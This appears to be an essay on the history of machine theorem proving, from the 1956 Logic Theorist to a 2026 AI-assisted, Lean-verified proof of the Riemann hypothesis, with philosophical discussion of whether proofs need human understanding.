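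Psychologists cannot replace one step of a person's calculation with another and rerun it, as researchers can with a network. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble the two systems that Lemer and colleagues tested in their patients, one for rough quantities and one for memorised facts. But the model learned from an enormous amount of text, while children learn to add by counting and being taught, so similar abilities could easily have different mechanisms. Evidence that people combine two such paths would have to come from their own sums. Someone who combined a poor estimate of size with the correct last digit might answer 85 or 105 to 36 + 59. Forgetting to carry also gives 85, but never 105, so only 105 would distinguish this method from that mistake.

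## 1956 to 2026: Machines that prove theorems, and what they test

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of the theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. According to Newell and Shaw, it discovered proofs "in much the same way as a human does". It mostly worked backwards. To prove B, for example, it would look for a known theorem of the form "if A, then B" and then try to prove A. Its methods were heuristics, which often help but are not guaranteed to work.

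Hao Wang, who later recorded Gödel's remarks on minds and machines, wrote a program very different from Newell, Shaw and Simon's in the summer of 1958. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) compared the two programs on the 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had tried.

| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
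| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program went on to prove all 200-plus theorems in the book's first five chapters. The computer took about 37 minutes, all but three of them spent reading in the theorems and printing the proofs.

Its method amounts to a systematic search for a counterexample. Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. In a counterexample, "P or Q" would be false and P would be true. But "P or Q" is false only when P and Q are both false, so P would have to be both true and false. Therefore no counterexample exists, and the steps of the failed search form a proof. Each step removes one logical word, so the search always ends. Logic students learn similar methods, but few mathematicians look for proofs this way.

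The two programs ran on different computers, but Wang blamed the gap on a "fundamental inadequacy" in the heuristic approach. His criticism is fair if the aim is to prove theorems. Newell, Shaw and Simon also wanted to explain how people solve problems, and speed doesn't matter for that. But their 38 successes were not evidence that the program worked as people do, because Wang's program proved the same theorems by another method. The 14 failures could have been more informative, if people had trouble with the same theorems. Newell and Simon later looked for better evidence by comparing a successor program with recordings of students who thought aloud while solving logic problems.

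Wang thought Gödel's theorems hardly mattered for this kind of work, because nobody had found an ordinary theorem of number theory that the usual axioms could not prove. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a fairly natural statement about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but such examples are still rare.

### From textbook theorems to open problems

Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. It took much longer. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP answered an algebra question from the 1930s, but computers settled few other well-known problems by themselves until language models improved. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

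Within a year, AI systems were solving research problems too. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), describes a test of four AI systems on ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The systems used models that were publicly available in May 2026, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In September, Scientific American reported, an OpenAI model proved that the standard equations for fluid flow sometimes predict infinite speeds.

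Claude also failed that summer when Anthropic set it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and it produced a weaker result about the same subject. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and that its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches, but another approach succeeded three months later.

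### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to a limit on how irregular the primes can be. The standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in the estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

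On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement. The argument grew out of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, which limits how many points a curve can have over a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated five times, there can be at most 20 points.

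Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the powers of primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

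Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as an ordinary paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments to help a reader. Alpöge said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke, and the real figure was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

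A computer-checked proof can still mislead people if the formal statement does not mean what they think it does, or if the checker is faulty. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement, which comes from Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors, and several checkers, some written in other languages by outside programmers, accepted the result.

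Formal proofs also guarantee that two of these checkers would never let an invalid argument through, but the guarantee takes set theory for granted. Some such assumption is needed because the guarantee implies that Lean's logic is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove that from Lean's own assumptions if those assumptions are consistent.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it.

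### What the proof refutes

At least one computer program has contributed a deep and original idea to a proof. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and people have said much the same of computers ever since. They were wrong if they meant that no program would ever contribute such an idea. More cautious predictions also failed. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that he found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription. By the following August he said that the best models surpassed him at some tasks.

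Tao warns that much of the public evidence about AI in mathematics is biased, because companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. This makes it hard to say how often AI succeeds, but a single success is enough to refute the claim that it never can. In response to the suspicion that AI has been solving the famous problems that happen to be easy for it, Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test. Alpöge's guidance is a better reason for caution, because the proof doesn't show that Claude would have found it alone, though by Alpöge's account the decisive steps were Claude's.

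The events of November have no bearing on Lucas's Gödelian argument. He claimed that every consistent machine misses some truth that a mind can see, which is compatible with machines proving hard theorems such as the Riemann hypothesis. If AI had failed to prove the hypothesis for another century, that would not have supported him either. His argument fails because he assumed that people can know whether a machine as powerful as themselves is consistent.

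The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it belongs to a fixed formal system. A machine that checked every possible text in order, like the one Turing described in 1936, would eventually have printed the proof. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that such a search is usually hopelessly slow. Even if each of the 76,000 lines in the short version had only ten characters, and each character could be only one of two symbols, there would be more than 10²²⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length. Claude's achievement was to find a proof among so many possible texts, whereas Gödelian arguments concern truths that have no proof in the system.

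The division of labour between Claude and Lean also bears on Turing's view that a machine must be able to make mistakes to be intelligent. Claude can pursue hundreds of bad ideas, since Lean will reject any proof with a gap. But if Lean's logic is sound, everything that passes is true, and the incompleteness theorems apply to the whole collection, however inventive the search. To get past that limit, the model would have to propose new axioms, and Lean has no way to check whether an axiom is true. Gödel thought that the search for axioms was where minds might surpass machines. The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to need any new ones. (The proof also settles Koellner's example, since PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom must be consistent.)

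Claude's proof weakens Penrose's position more than Lucas's, because Penrose also used a non-computational capacity for understanding to explain how people solve unfamiliar problems. He could reply that Claude learned from human mathematics. Tao similarly argues that these models depend on theories that people spent centuries building and rebuilding. That explains where the model's knowledge came from, but the process that led from that knowledge to a new proof ran on computers.

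None of this shows that people prove theorems the way Claude does. The Logic Theorist and Wang's program proved the same theorems by different routes, and there isn't yet a human proof to compare with Claude's. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo says his separate 940-page attempt at the hypothesis is far from ready. Nor can anyone learn much from the finished proof about how Claude found it. Researchers have had to work hard to trace how a model adds two small numbers, and Tao notes that AI tools give little insight into how they solve problems, especially when companies keep the workings secret.

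### Whether a proof needs a reader

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole argument, so anyone who accepted it was relying partly on an experiment. Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, so a proof that nobody can survey is still a proof, but people need another way to check it.

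The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that an AI's proof should not count if no human understands it. De Toffoli had proposed in 2021 that proofs must be shareable, so that people with the right training could grasp the reasoning from a presentation of it. A proof with seventeen million lines and no comments does badly by that standard. The Lean and Mathlib communities took the other view when they certified the proof before anybody could explain it. *Will AI kill us all* also welcomes proofs of statements that people have failed to prove, since proof is how mathematicians validate discoveries.

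But *Will AI kill us all* also describes some proofs as far more valuable than others. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his argument. A few years later, Évariste Galois developed a framework that explains which equations have such formulas, and it transformed algebra. Both proofs were correct, so correctness cannot explain why Galois's was more valuable.

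Tao discussed this difference in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He described five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and getting it into the textbooks, often in a much better form. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so he expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down.

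Tao would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, if nobody can explain a proof properly, it is still "incomplete", even when a computer has checked every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic, but similarly says that an "arduous" journey towards "rigorous human understanding" lies ahead.

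Much of this disagreement is about what mathematicians should want, and both sides can accept that the hypothesis is true. Teller seems right about the word "proof", because the short version's validity doesn't depend on whether anybody has understood it. Tao is right that mathematicians will still have work to do until somebody does, because they can't easily reuse an idea they haven't grasped. The mechanist thesis is about which statements a mind can prove, so only the narrower sense of "proof" matters for it. The idealised mathematician could read all 17 million lines without getting tired.

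### Testing for understanding

The questions after Tao's talk would test understanding better than the talk itself, since someone could memorise a talk, or a language model could write one. For instance, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function in 1936 that has much in common with the zeta function but has zeros off the line. Somebody who understands the new proof should be able to say which step fails for that function. They should also be able to find an error that a colleague has planted, identify unnecessary parts of the argument, and adapt the proof to related problems.

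The answers to such questions are outputs too. The questions test whether someone can handle cases they have not prepared for. The same kind of test distinguishes a person who can add from one who has memorised a table of sums. In this sense, understanding is a testable ability that a machine could have.

On 23 November, soon after the announcement, Maier wrote that no one, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end. By then Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The rewritten version of 25 November is some evidence that Claude could tell which parts were unnecessary, though it may be shorter partly because Claude merged repeated passages, which takes no great insight.

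Some people mean more than this by "understanding". Penrose thought it requires awareness, and Block held that a system could give all the right answers without any intelligence of its own. Asking questions about the zeta function would not settle whether Claude, or a colleague, has the experience of seeing why the theorem is true. But mathematicians do not usually treat that experience as proof of understanding, and Poincaré sometimes had it about ideas that turned out to be wrong.
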